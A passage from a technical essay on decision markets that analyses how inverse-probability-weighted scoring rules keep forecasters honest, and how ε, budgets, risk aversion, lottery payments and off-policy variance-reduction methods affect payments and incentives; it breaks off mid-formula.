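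With two actions and two outcomes, the possible tables form a square, with the forecast for solar along one side and the forecast for wind along the other. The tables that exclude wind all lie on a curve, which in the example is the edge where the forecast for wind is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that in general the tables that exclude some action form a nowhere dense set, meaning that every region of tables, however small, contains a smaller region with no such tables. They doubt that the exception has much practical use.

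The printed proof of this has a gap, because it assumes the probability is exactly zero at tables that may only be limits of tables where it is zero. The theorem is still sound. G is continuous, so its lowest point moves continuously as the forecasts for the other actions change. The tables where the probability is zero therefore lie on a continuous curve or surface and can't be dense in any region.

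Chen and Kash had shown that a decision rule has no strictly proper score if two different tables give the same choice probabilities and differ only in the rows of excluded actions. They left open which other rules without full support might have such a score. The zero-slope condition and the theorem about nowhere dense sets greatly narrow the possibilities.

The formula is a special case of a theorem in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012). The theorem covers any arrangement in which a person reports private information and the expected reward is linear in the truth, apart from an added constant. Such an arrangement rewards honesty exactly when its rewards come from a convex function and its slopes, in the way described above. Examples include ordinary scoring rules and auctions in which bidders reveal what an item is worth to them. Chen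 and Kash had to derive their formula from scratch because a table of conditional forecasts is neither a single probability distribution nor a set of values for items, but Frongillo and Kash obtain it in a few lines.

Their version also applies when the decision maker accepts only certain tables, for example those with forecasts in whole percentages. This restriction makes it only slightly easier to rule out actions. If the forecasts about solar are fixed, a lone expert could rule out wind with only one of the 101 possible percentages. If that percentage is zero and the score is quadratic, an expert who gives wind less than a 0.5% chance will round down to zero and so rule it out. This is probably the most useful form of the exception, though it rules out only actions that are almost certain to fail. The proportional rule would still choose the worse of solar and wind 5 times out of 11.

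The exception doesn't carry over to markets. Chen and Kash use the same decision rule and score, with current forecasts of 0.8 for one action and 0.7 for the other. A trader who agrees with both forecasts earns nothing by leaving them alone, but earns 0.005 on average by changing both to 0.75. The trader receives the score of the new table and pays the score of the previous one. The two errors lower the new table's expected score by 0.005, but the change also evens out the choice probabilities, which lowers the previous table's expected score by 0.01. Once both forecasts are 0.75, another trader with the original beliefs would leave them there, and the company could no longer tell which action was better.

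This happens because the score uses the choice probabilities implied by each trader's own table. In a market, the company must divide by the probabilities it actually uses. If the final table excludes an action, that action's probability is zero, and the company can't divide by it.

### Ways around the theorem

A decision maker who always takes the best-looking action can still elicit an honest forecast for that action, though not for the others. Suppose a company pays a lone expert 2p − p² if the action succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the forecast for the action taken. The expert's expected payment for an honest forecast is p², so they want the company to take the action most likely to succeed. In the solar and wind example, they expect 0.16 from wind and 0.11 from solar. They report wind's 2/5 honestly, but they can give solar any lower figure without changing their expected payment.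 Chen and Kash call such a score quasi-strictly proper. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* credits Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with showing a related limit in 2020, that when reports determine the decision, a decision maker can truthfully elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action.

Other schemes change what the forecasters predict or what they know. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking forecasters to predict an observable proxy for each action's consequences. The company can score these forecasts whatever it decides, so it can always choose the action that looks best. The quality of its decisions then depends on how closely the proxy tracks the outcome the company cares about.

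*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) gives a strictly proper scheme with a deterministic rule for forecasters who all report at the same time. None of them knows what the others will report, so each sees some chance of any action, and this uncertainty replaces the random draw. The last trader in a public market lacks this uncertainty because they can see the table and work out how their own report will change the decision.

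*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) lists another approach, in which forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. This approach needs at least two forecasters, whereas the weighted score works with one.

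## Calculations of payment size, risk and the cost of bad actions

A company that wants honest forecasts for every action can't rule any of them out, but it can decide how small a chance to give the bad ones. Let ε be the probability of taking the worse of two actions, and let Δ be the amount by which that action is worse on average. Compared with always taking the better action, exploration costs εΔ on average. If the largest ordinary net score for the worse action is c, the largest weighted one is c/ε. The product of the two is

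εΔ × c/ε = cΔ,

which doesn't contain ε. Each time the company halves the average cost of exploration, it doubles the largest payment.

### The price of a smaller chance

In the solar and wind example, the honest trader lowers solar from 2/3 to 1/3, and the company then takes solar with probability ε. If it does, the trader gains or pays (2/3)/ε. The mean payment is 2/9 for every ε. The mean of the squared payment is ε × (2/3)²/ε² = 4/(9ε), so the variance is 4/(9ε) − (2/9)². The last column of the table shows how much exploration lowers the company's chance of a profit if the trader's beliefs are right, in which case Δ = 2/5 − 1/3 = 1/15.

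| ε | Payment if the company takes solar | Mean payment | Standard deviation | Cost of exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±6.7 | 2/9 | 2.1 | 0.67 percentage points |
| 0.01 | ±67 | 2/9 | 6.7 | 0.067 percentage points |
| 0.001 | ±667 | 2/9 | 21 | 0.0067 percentage points |

The standard deviation grows more slowly than the payments because the payments become rarer as they grow. With ε at 0.001, a trader who made a thousand corrections like this one, in separate decisions, would have a 37% chance of never receiving or paying anything.

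Suppose a point of score is worth $1,000 and a profitable investment is worth $1 million. With ε at 0.1, exploration costs the company $6,667 on average, and the trader can gain or lose $6,667. With ε at 0.001, exploration costs $67, and the trader can gain or lose $666,667. The trader's expected gain is $222 either way. The correction is worth far more than that to the company because it makes wind the likely choice instead of solar. With ε at 0.1, it raises the probability of wind from 0.1 to 0.9, which is worth 0.8 × $66,667 = $53,333 on average, eight times the cost of exploration.

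The best ε depends on what large payments cost the company. Suppose it must keep enough money in reserve to pay this trader, and that each dollar in reserve costs it 5 cents. The reserve then costs $33/ε and exploration costs $66,667 × ε. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, at an ε of about 0.022, where each is about $1,490.

The calculation is less favorable when one of the actions could be disastrous, because Δ is much larger but c is not. If the worse action loses $1 billion more than the better one, taking it one time in a thousand costs $1 million on average. To reduce this to $1,000, the company would have to set ε at one in a million, which would make the trader's possible gain or loss $667 million. The average also understates the risk to a company that couldn't survive the loss.

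### Fitting the probabilities to a budget

In a decision market, the traders' net scores add up to the score of the final forecast minus the score of the opening one. The company's total payment is this difference for the action it takes, divided by the probability of choosing that action. Its worst-case loss is the largest possible total payment, which depends on how small the choice probabilities can get but not on the number of traders. Chen and colleagues (2011) conclude that this loss is unbounded if the probability of any action can come arbitrarily close to zero.

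Full support doesn't prevent this. Suppose the company chooses the worse-looking option with a probability equal to a tenth of that option's forecast chance of a profit, or 1% if the forecast is exactly zero, so that every option always has some chance. If the market opens at 1/2, traders lower the worse option's forecast to 0.1, and the company takes that option and makes a loss, it owes 48 points. It owes 500 if they lower the forecast to 0.01, and 5,000 if they lower it to 0.001. A company that wants to limit how much it can owe needs a minimum probability for every option, even if it waits for the final table before choosing the probabilities.

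Chen and colleagues propose a decision rule, approx-max, that derives the minimum from a budget. The expected payment to traders is the same under every decision rule with full support, so the company does best to take the best-looking action as often as it can afford to. Approx-max first finds the largest total that the company might owe for each action before dividing by the choice probability. It then divides this amount by the budget b:

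minimum probability of a = largest value over outcomes of [S(final forecast) − S(opening forecast)] / b.

At this probability, the weighted payment for the action is at most b. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than 1, the budget is too small. Otherwise, the action that looks best receives the remaining probability.

Suppose the solar and wind markets both open at 1/2, and solar closes at 1/3 and wind at 2/5. Under the quadratic score, the company could owe up to 0.278 points for solar and 0.18 for wind, before weighting.

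| Budget in points | Minimum for solar | Minimum for wind | Left over | Resulting probability of wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.908 | 0.944 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.180 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| 0.4 | 0.694 | 0.450 | none | budget too small |

The smallest workable budget for this final table is 0.278 + 0.18 = 0.458 points. That is also the most the company could lose on two separate prediction markets if someone could observe both outcomes. The company doesn't know the final table in advance, so it must allow for forecasts of certainty, on which it could lose half a point per option. It therefore needs a budget of at least 1 point for two options and 5 points for ten.

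The formula fails when the final forecast for an action equals the opening one. The company then owes nothing in total for that action, so the action's minimum probability is zero. Suppose one trader raises the forecast for solar from 1/2 to 2/3 and another moves it back to 1/2. If wind looks better, the company will never choose solar, and the second trader earns nothing for the correction. The company can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum probability.

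Without one, a related problem arises when the final forecast is close but not equal to the opening forecast. Suppose the second trader moves solar to 0.51 and the budget is 5 points. The minimum probability of solar is then about 0.004. If the company takes solar and makes a profit, it owes the first trader 70 points and collects 65 from the second. If it makes a loss, it collects 98 points from the first trader and owes the second 93. The company stays within its budget only if the losing trader pays. This case is also an exception to the conclusion about unbounded losses. The probability of solar can approach zero while the company's total payment stays at or below 5 points, because the final forecast approaches the opening one at the same time. The payments to and from individual traders still grow without limit.

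### Shrinking the scores

The company could instead limit payments by making each point worth less. In the table below, it multiplies every weighted score by ε, so the trader who corrects solar never gains or loses more than $667. Honesty remains best, because multiplying all payments by a constant doesn't change which report has the highest mean. But this scaling also multiplies the penalty for errors by ε. Under the quadratic score, an error of δ in the forecast of a profit lowers the average score by 2δ² points before scaling and by 2δ²ε afterwards.

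| ε | Largest payment for the solar correction | Expected gain from the correction | Expected cost of reporting 0.3 for wind instead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $667 | $22 | $2.00 |
| 0.01 | $667 | $2.22 | $0.20 |
| 0.001 | $667 | $0.22 | $0.02 |

When ε is 0.001, the trader can gain only 22 cents from a correction worth tens of thousands of dollars to the company, so the trader has little reason to study the question.

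The company may also use a different multiplier for each action, as long as it fixes them in advance. If the multiplier for action a is w(a), a forecaster who reports P and believes Q expects

Σ w(a) Q(a, ω) S(P(a), ω).

Each row still has its highest value at the honest forecast, as long as its multiplier is positive. A company that expects to choose solar rarely could give solar a multiplier of 0.1 and leave wind at 1, but it has to commit to these multipliers before it sees the forecasts. If the traders then convince it that solar is better, wind becomes the rare choice, and the payments for wind are as large as they would be without a multiplier.

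Multipliers that depend on the report don't keep forecasts honest. In the extreme case, the multiplier is the choice probability itself. It cancels the division and leaves the ordinary score, which rewarded the lie about wind. A limit on how much the company scales up any score has a similar effect. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and the company divides by the choice probability but never multiplies a score by more than 10. The honest trader, who should receive 100 times the ordinary score for solar, receives only 10 times and expects

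0.01 × 10 × 2/9 ≈ 0.022.

If the trader also claims that wind has a 0.3 chance of a profit, the company takes solar with probability 0.99. The trader then earns the full 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and the lie reduces the expected payment by only 0.01 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.002. The dishonest trader expects about 0.220, ten times as much as the honest one. A company that promises the full weighted score but runs out of money at some point creates the same incentive.

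The company could base a trader's multiplier on the forecasts posted before that trader arrived, since the trader can't change those. But successive traders would then have different multipliers. Their net scores would no longer add up to the difference between the final and opening scores, so the company's worst-case loss could grow with the number of trades.

### Who bears the risk when traders buy assets

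Traders in a scored market may owe money after the decision. In Wang and Pfeiffer's version, a winning asset pays $1 divided by the choice probability. Traders pay in advance, so those who only buy can't lose more than they spent, however small the choice probability turns out to be. The company bears the rest of the risk.

Wang and Pfeiffer give an example with two actions, two outcomes for each, and logarithmic scores. All forecasts start at 0.5. A trader raises the forecast for the first outcome of the first action to 0.88 by buying two assets for $1.43, and the forecast for the second outcome of the second action to 0.73 by buying one for $0.62. The total cost is $2.05. The table gives the worst-case losses that follow from Wang and Pfeiffer's formulas.

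| Probability of the first action | Scored market: trader | Scored market: company | Asset market: trader | Asset market: company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.87 | $1.13 | $2.05 | $1.95 |
| 0.1 | $14.34 | $5.66 | $2.05 | $17.95 |
| 0.01 | $143.38 | $56.62 | $2.05 | $197.95 |

In both markets, the two worst-case losses add up to $2 divided by the probability of the first action, which is $4, $20 and $200 for probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. This sum is the difference between what the trader receives when right about the first action and when wrong, and in any strictly proper market that difference must grow in proportion to 1/ε. Trading in assets moves the liability from the trader to the company without reducing it.

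Assets also expose the company to a loss that a minimum probability can't limit. In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who keeps buying the same asset drives its price toward its $1 payout, so further purchases hardly add to the organizer's possible loss. In the decision market, an asset for an action with probability 0.1 can cost almost $1 and pay $10. Someone who buys 100 of them, starting from a price of $0.50, spends about $99 and collects $1,000 if the company takes the action and the outcome occurs. Most of this purchase is a bet on the company's random draw. The company can't know in advance how many people will want to make such bets, so no fixed deposit is sure to cover its losses.

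The same feature lets the company pass its risk to a trader. A bundle containing one asset for each outcome of an action costs $1 and pays $1 divided by the choice probability if the company takes that action, whatever the outcome. Buying or selling bundles doesn't change the forecasts. A trader who sells enough bundles while making a forecast can reproduce the payments of the scored market or take over all of the company's risk. If the trader takes over the risk, the company pays the trader $0.95 in advance and owes nothing more, but the trader may owe $20 when the first action has a probability of 0.1.

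Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could sell the bundles instead. In this example, an insurer sells the company two bundles for the first action and one for the second, for $3 in total. If the first action has a probability of 0.1, the insurer pays $20 one time in ten and $1.11 the other nine times, an average of $3. The company's worst-case loss is again $0.95, and the trader still can't lose more than $2.05.

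The insurer needs no opinion about either action, because the payout depends only on the random draw. An insurer serving many companies could spread the risk over many independent draws. But unless the company promises a minimum probability, the insurer doesn't know the largest possible payout when it sells the bundles. It must also trust the company to draw fairly. Wang and Pfeiffer expect insurers to charge a fee, which the company might be willing to pay to explore less.

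### Forecasters who dislike risk

Chen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that experts are risk-neutral when the reward is relatively small. But dividing by a small probability makes the reward large. Even under an ordinary quadratic score, risk-averse forecasters have a reason to report probabilities closer to 1/2 than they believe, because this narrows the gap between the two possible payments. In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) studied how reports change when payments increase, both in theory and by experiment, and found complex distortions.

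In a decision market, risk aversion also brings back the incentive to steer the decision. A trader can reduce their risk by making the action they have corrected more likely, because its score is then divided by a larger probability. Suppose a point is worth $1,000 and the company follows the 90% rule. The trader has $10,000 and values money by its logarithm, a common model of risk aversion in which halving one's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good. The trader can report honestly or put wind at 0.33, just below solar.

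| Trader's figure for wind | Probability of solar | Payment if the company takes solar | Expected payment | Equivalent certain payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (honest) | 0.1 | ±$6,667 | $222 | −$26 |
| 0.33 | 0.9 | ±$741 | $212 | $180 |

This trader would rather stay out of the market than make an honest correction, but would make the dishonest one. A trader of this kind needs about $190,000 for the honest correction to be the better choice of the two. With ε at 0.01 the trader needs about $2.1 million, and with ε at 0.001 about $21.5 million. If the company makes points worth $10 instead of $1,000, all of these amounts fall by a factor of 100, so $1,900 is enough under the 90% rule. But reporting 0.3 for wind instead of 0.4 then costs the trader only 20 cents on average.

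### Forecasters who cannot pay their losses

Traders who can't pay what they owe have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate. Suppose the same market has a risk-neutral trader who can lose at most $1,000. If the trader honestly lowers the forecast of solar's chance of a profit to 1/3, then in the rare case that solar is chosen, the trader either gains $6,667 or has a loss capped at $1,000. The expected payment is $411. If the trader instead claims that solar has no chance of a profit, the possible gain rises to $8,889. The trader would owe $17,778 if solar made a profit, but the loss is still capped at $1,000, so the expected payment rises to $559. For a trader who could pay in full, the expected payment from this exaggerated report would be zero.

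A trader without full liability can expect to gain $230 by moving the forecast for solar from 2/3 to zero, even if they believe 2/3 is correct. This false report leaves the company with a worthless forecast. With full liability, the trader would lose $889 on average by making it.

It can prevent this by requiring a deposit that covers the worst possible loss. For the honest correction, the deposit is $6,667 under the 90% rule and $666,667 with ε at 0.001, while the expected gain is $222. A deposit of that size would exclude most people who might have useful information.

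A company that consults a single forecaster can avoid ever collecting money from them. The quadratic score for a profit-or-loss forecast lies between −1 and 1. If the company adds 1 to the score before dividing by the choice probability, the payment is never negative. This adds one point per action to the expected payment, whatever the forecaster reports. An honest forecaster in the solar and wind example then expects about 3.08 points instead of 1.08. This method doesn't suit an open market, where the company would have to pay everyone who posted a forecast, including people who left the current forecast unchanged.

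### Paying in lottery tickets

Economists have a way of rewarding forecasts that in theory works for any attitude to risk. Instead of paying more money for a better score, the experimenter gives the forecaster a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, calculate a loss that grows with the forecaster's error, such as the squared error. They then draw a random number evenly from zero up to some maximum K, and pay the prize if the loss is below that number. The chance of winning is

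1 − loss/K.

A forecaster who prefers winning to losing wants the highest chance of winning, which means the lowest expected loss. The curvature of their utility doesn't matter, because only two payments are possible.

The formula gives the right chance only if the loss can't exceed K. Dividing a score by a choice probability of ε can make it 1/ε times as large, so K has to grow by the same factor, and every error then costs the forecaster only ε times as much in chances of winning. For a single forecaster, the company could award the prize with probability

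(ε/2) × (S + 1) / R(P, a),

where ε is now a fixed minimum that every choice probability respects. This is never more than 1. The choice probability cancels as before, so honesty gives the highest overall chance of winning. An honest forecaster in the solar and wind example wins with probability 1.54ε. Reporting 0.3 for wind instead of 0.4 lowers that probability by 0.01ε, which is a tenth of a percentage point when ε is 0.1 and a thousandth of a percentage point when ε is 0.001.

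The company can make up for this by offering a larger prize. A prize of 2/ε points has the same expected cost as paying points directly, about 3.08 points. At $1,000 a point, the prize is $20,000 when ε is 0.1 and $2 million when ε is 0.001. In theory, lottery tickets work for forecasters who dislike risk and those who can't pay, but the company still faces the same tradeoff between exploration and the largest payment.

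A company with several forecasters might offer them a single prize, which would fix its cost. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows that no deterministic method of picking the winner gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly, and presents randomized methods that do. But if forecasters' chances of winning had to reflect weighted scores, an error would again change those chances by an amount proportional to ε.

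Experiments with ordinary forecasts give mixed evidence that people respond to lottery tickets as the theory assumes. Hossain and Okui asked 153 students at Hokkaido University for the chance of drawing a certain color of ball from an urn of known composition. Their reports had a root-mean-square error of about 10 percentage points with lottery tickets and 13 with the quadratic score. Under the quadratic score, the more risk-averse students stayed closer to 50%. In a second experiment, students estimated a company's earnings, and the two methods did equally well, as theory predicted.

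Studies of choices between gambles disagree on whether paying people in lottery tickets makes them act as if they were risk-neutral. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, found larger departures from risk neutrality with tickets than with money. *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* reports a statistically significant shift toward risk neutrality. Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, found that, depending on the task, fewer than half of participants behaved as if they were risk-neutral.

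The evidence most relevant to weighted scores concerns small penalties. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that an experimenter had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report it for a chance to win $8 under Hossain and Okui's rule. A student who is told that the probability of red is 80% has an 84% chance of winning by reporting 80% and an 83% chance by reporting 70%. Falsely reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue, which may appeal to someone who wants to hedge.

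When the students could see these figures, 41.5% of their reports differed from the number they had just been told, and the errors tended toward 50%. With a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, the share was 32.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A third group knew only that there was an $8 prize and that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning it. In that group, 21.7% of reports differed from the number, and the errors no longer tended toward 50%. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyzed the data in a replication report and confirmed the bias toward 50%.

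In that experiment, an error of 10 percentage points lowered a student's chance of winning by one percentage point, an average loss of 8 cents. With the same prize, the weighted lottery would reduce the average loss to 0.8 cents when ε is 0.1 and to 0.08 cents when ε is 0.01. A larger prize could bring the average loss back to 8 cents, but the error would still lower the chance of winning by less than one percentage point. It isn't known whether people respond to the average loss or to the change in their chance of winning.

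The company could instead tell forecasters only that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, without showing them the formula, as Danz and colleagues did with their third group. Professional traders with money at stake would probably ask for the formula. If forecasters will accept without proof that honesty is best, the company may not need the lottery either. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports an online comparison in which elaborate payment methods, including the lottery rule, did not always produce better data than asking people what they believed.

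## Statistical results on inverse probability weights

Dividing a score by a small choice probability makes payments large and erratic. Statisticians have used the same division since 1952 to estimate totals from samples whose members had unequal chances of selection, and they have developed many ways to make the estimates less variable. Some of these methods also work for paying forecasters, but others bring back the incentive to lie.

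### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Surveys often give some members of a population a higher chance of selection than others. Suppose a ministry wants to know the total wheat harvest of 2 large farms and 100 small ones. It inspects each large farm with probability 1/2 and each small farm with probability 1/20. If it took the average harvest of the inspected farms and multiplied it by 102, the result would usually be too high, because large farms are overrepresented in the sample.

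Horvitz and Thompson (1952) proposed what is now called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* presents it as dividing each sampled value by its probability of being included in the sample, then adding up the results. If large farms are inspected with probability 1/2 and small farms with probability 1/20, each inspected large farm counts as two farms and each inspected small farm as twenty. A farm with harvest y and inclusion probability p contributes y/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its contribution averages to y. The sum over all farms therefore averages to the true total. This requires no assumptions about the harvests, only that every inclusion probability is known and above zero.

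Off-policy evaluation applies the same idea to decisions. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the example of a website that chooses an advertisement for each visitor. The site records whether the visitor clicks on that advertisement, but has no record of how the visitor would have responded to the others. Its operators want to use these records to estimate how many clicks a different way of choosing would produce, without trying it on real visitors.

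A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability. The logging policy μ produced the records, and the target policy π is the one to evaluate. If r is the reward that followed an action, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, the inverse propensity estimate from n records is

(1/n) Σ r × π(a)/μ(a).

Suppose the site chose at random between advertisements A and B for each of 1,000 visitors, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and showed A to 900 and B to 100. A received 90 clicks and B received 20, an overall click rate of 11%. To estimate the click rate if it showed each advertisement half the time, the site counts each click on A as 0.5/0.9 and each click on B as 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted total is 50 + 100 = 150, or a click rate of 15%, halfway between A's 10% and B's 20%.

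### The same formula in two fields

Paying a forecaster amounts to off-policy evaluation with a single record:

Inverse propensity estimate: r × π(a)/μ(a)

Importance-weighted score: S(P(a), ω) × 1/R(P, a)

| Off-policy evaluation | Paying a forecaster |
|---|---|
| Reward r | Score of the forecast for the action taken |
| Probability under the logging policy | Choice probability |
| Probability under the target policy | 1 for every action |
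| Number of records n | 1 |

The weights of 1 are the policy that chooses every action equally often, multiplied by the number of actions, so they don't add up to 1 and aren't themselves a policy. The weighted score estimates the total score that the forecast would receive if the company could take every action and observe every outcome. Chen and colleagues describe the decision maker as implementing an unbiased estimator of the future, and Boeken and colleagues call the method inverse probability weighting.

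The data arise differently in the two settings. The website's visitors have already clicked or not clicked, and nothing the analyst does can change the records. The analyst wants a small mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, and so will accept a little bias for a much lower variance. A forecaster, however, knows the payment formula beforehand and can choose a report that raises the expected payment. If the bias depends on the report, the forecaster can profit from it. A method of reducing variance is therefore suitable for paying forecasters only if an honest report still has a higher expected payment than any other.

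### Where the variance comes from

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. For a forecaster, let m(a) be the average score they expect if the company takes action a, and v(a) the variance of that score. Once the company has taken action a, the weighted payment has mean m(a)/R(a) and variance v(a)/R(a)². The total variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means:

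V₁ = Σ R(a) × v(a)/R(a)² = Σ v(a)/R(a)

V₂ = Σ R(a) × m(a)²/R(a)² − (Σ m(a))² = Σ m(a)²/R(a) − (Σ m(a))²

V₁ comes from uncertainty about the outcome and V₂ from the random draw of an action. With n independent records, the mean squared error is (V₁ + V₂)/n.

Take a single expert who honestly reports a 1/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind, when the company takes solar with probability 0.1 and wind with probability 0.9. Under the quadratic score, solar has a mean score of 5/9 and a variance of 8/81, or about 0.099. Wind has a mean score of 0.52 and a variance of 0.0384. So

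V₁ = 0.099/0.1 + 0.0384/0.9 ≈ 1.03

V₂ = 0.309/0.1 + 0.270/0.9 − 1.157 ≈ 2.23,

and the total is about 3.26. More than two thirds of the variance comes from the draw. As solar's probability ε shrinks, both parts grow in proportion to 1/ε.

### Capping the weights

Capping the weights is a simple way to reduce the variance. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) tests two ways of setting the cap in a policy evaluation exercise that uses 30% of the data for training and 70% for evaluation. Both gave more accurate estimates than the uncapped weights.

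A cap fails as a way of paying forecasters. In the earlier example, with ε at 0.01 and a cap of 10, an honest last trader expected about 0.02, and one who reported 0.3 for wind expected ten times as much. Even a trader who declares wind hopeless expects

2/9 − 0.01 × 10 × 0.32 ≈ 0.19,

because the cap also shrinks the penalty for the false claim.

Raising the cap helps only when the cap is close to the full weight of 100, at which it would have no effect. The company would need a cap of at least 92 to make honest reporting better than reporting 0.3 for wind, and about 96 to make it better than reporting 0.33.

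A cap doesn't harm honesty when the forecasts can't influence the choice probabilities, because it then multiplies each row by a fixed number. But it can still mislead an analyst. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) points out that a cap changes what is being estimated, shifting it toward cases where both actions had a reasonable chance. Confidence intervals may then contain the true answer much less often than they should. The paper shows that standard methods can fail in this setting even when the analyst knows the probabilities exactly.

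### Self-normalized weights

Another common method divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

Σ w r / Σ w, where w = π(a)/μ(a).

If a rare action turns up unusually often, the sum of the weights is too large, and the new denominator corrects for this. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) explains that the numerator and denominator tend to rise and fall together, so their ratio often varies less than the original estimate. The method is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the number of records grows.

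With a single decision, the weight cancels completely:

[S(P(a), ω)/R(a)] / [1/R(a)] = S(P(a), ω).

The result is the ordinary score, which rewarded the lie about wind. An estimator that averages the results for each action separately has the same problem. Li and colleagues show that this is equivalent to dividing by the observed frequency of an action instead of its probability. After one decision, the action taken has an observed frequency of 1, so the forecaster again receives the ordinary score.

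More decisions weaken the incentive to lie but may not remove it. Suppose the company builds at several similar sites, draws solar or wind separately for each under the 90% rule, and scores the same final table on all of them with self-normalized weights. The table below gives the last trader's expected net score, averaged over the solar and wind rows.

| Number of sites | Wind at 0.4 (honest) | Wind at 0.3 | Wind at 0.33 |
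|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.198 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| 100 | 0.1086 | 0.1038 | 0.1088 |
| No limit | 0.111 | 0.101 | 0.106 |

With ten sites, if the trader is honest, there is a 35% chance that the company never builds solar and the correction to solar earns nothing. On average, solar receives only 38% of the total weight. If the trader lies, solar becomes the common option and receives 62%. Honesty is better than reporting 0.3 only with more than about 50 sites, and even with 100 sites a trader does slightly better by reporting 0.33. If the two options were closer together, honesty would require still more sites, because a smaller lie would reverse their order.

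Machine learning has a similar problem when an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest self-normalized estimate. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how the algorithm can raise the estimate without improving the policy. Moving the policy away from the recorded actions shrinks the denominator, which is the sum of the weights. Earlier researchers called the general phenomenon propensity overfitting. The records are fixed here too, but the algorithm can change the policy under evaluation, and it exploits the formula much as a forecaster would.

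### Subtracting a baseline

A third method subtracts an expected score before dividing, then adds it back undivided. If b(a) is the baseline for action a, the forecaster receives

Σ b + [S(P(a), ω) − b(a)] / R(P, a),

where Σ b is the sum of the baselines for all the actions. The amount subtracted is b(a)/R(a) with probability R(a), which averages to Σ b, exactly the amount added. The expected payment is therefore the same as without a baseline, whatever the forecaster believes or reports, so honesty remains best.

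The general formula for strictly proper scores already allows for a baseline, since adding a constant to every slope in a row leaves the expected payment unchanged. A baseline of b(a) corresponds to adding −b(a).

For a single expert, a natural baseline is the score that the forecast implies for itself, which under the quadratic score is the sum of the squared probabilities in the row. In the example, this is 5/9 for solar and 0.52 for wind, for a total of 1.076. If the company takes solar and makes a profit, the expert now receives

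1.076 + (1/9 − 5/9)/0.1 ≈ −3.37.

This centers each row, so an honest expert expects 1.076 whichever action the company takes. The next table compares this payment with others that have the same expected value.

| Payment | Solar: profit, loss | Wind: profit, loss | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly divided score | 5.59, 12.26 | −0.19, 0.26 | 1.08 | 9.95 |
| Weighted score | 1.11, 7.78 | 0.31, 0.76 | 1.08 | 3.26 |
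| Weighted score, baseline of 1/2 per row | −2.89, 3.78 | 0.76, 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Weighted score, centered rows | −3.37, 3.30 | 0.81, 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

We can check the variance of the centered payment directly. After solar, the payment is 4.44 below the mean with probability 1/30 and 2.22 above it with probability 2/30, which contributes 0.988 to the variance. After wind, it is 0.27 below with probability 0.36 and 0.18 above with probability 0.54, which contributes 0.043. The sum is 1.03, the same as V₁, so centering has removed V₂ entirely.

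No other payment with the same expected value for every belief can have a lower variance for this expert. To keep those expected values fixed, the company can move all the payments in a row up or down together, but it can't change the gap between the payments for a profit and a loss. V₁ depends only on these gaps, so it is a lower bound on the variance, though it still grows as 1/ε. Centering cuts the variance from 39.9 to 9.9 when solar's probability is 0.01, and from 407 to 99 when it is 0.001.

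Centering also cuts the company's largest payment from 7.78 points to 3.30, but the expert may have to pay 3.37, whereas the plain weighted payments in this example were all positive. An expert who can't cover losses would also need a flat fee.

The method helps less in a market. Under the 90% rule, the honest trader's net payment has a variance of 4.40, of which V₁ makes up 3.95, so even the best baseline would remove only about a tenth. The net score already subtracts the previous forecast's score, which achieves most of what a baseline would. Paying each trader a baseline based on the size of their own move would also let traders bet on the random draw. A trader who moved solar from 2/3 to 1/3 and back would gain 4/9 of a point if the company took wind and lose 4 points if it took solar. The trader could repeat this fair bet as often as they liked, so the company couldn't limit its possible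 losses.

Statisticians have compared baselines with self-normalized weights. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider a single baseline β for all the records. They prove that the variance is lowest at

β* = Cov(w, wr)/Var(w),

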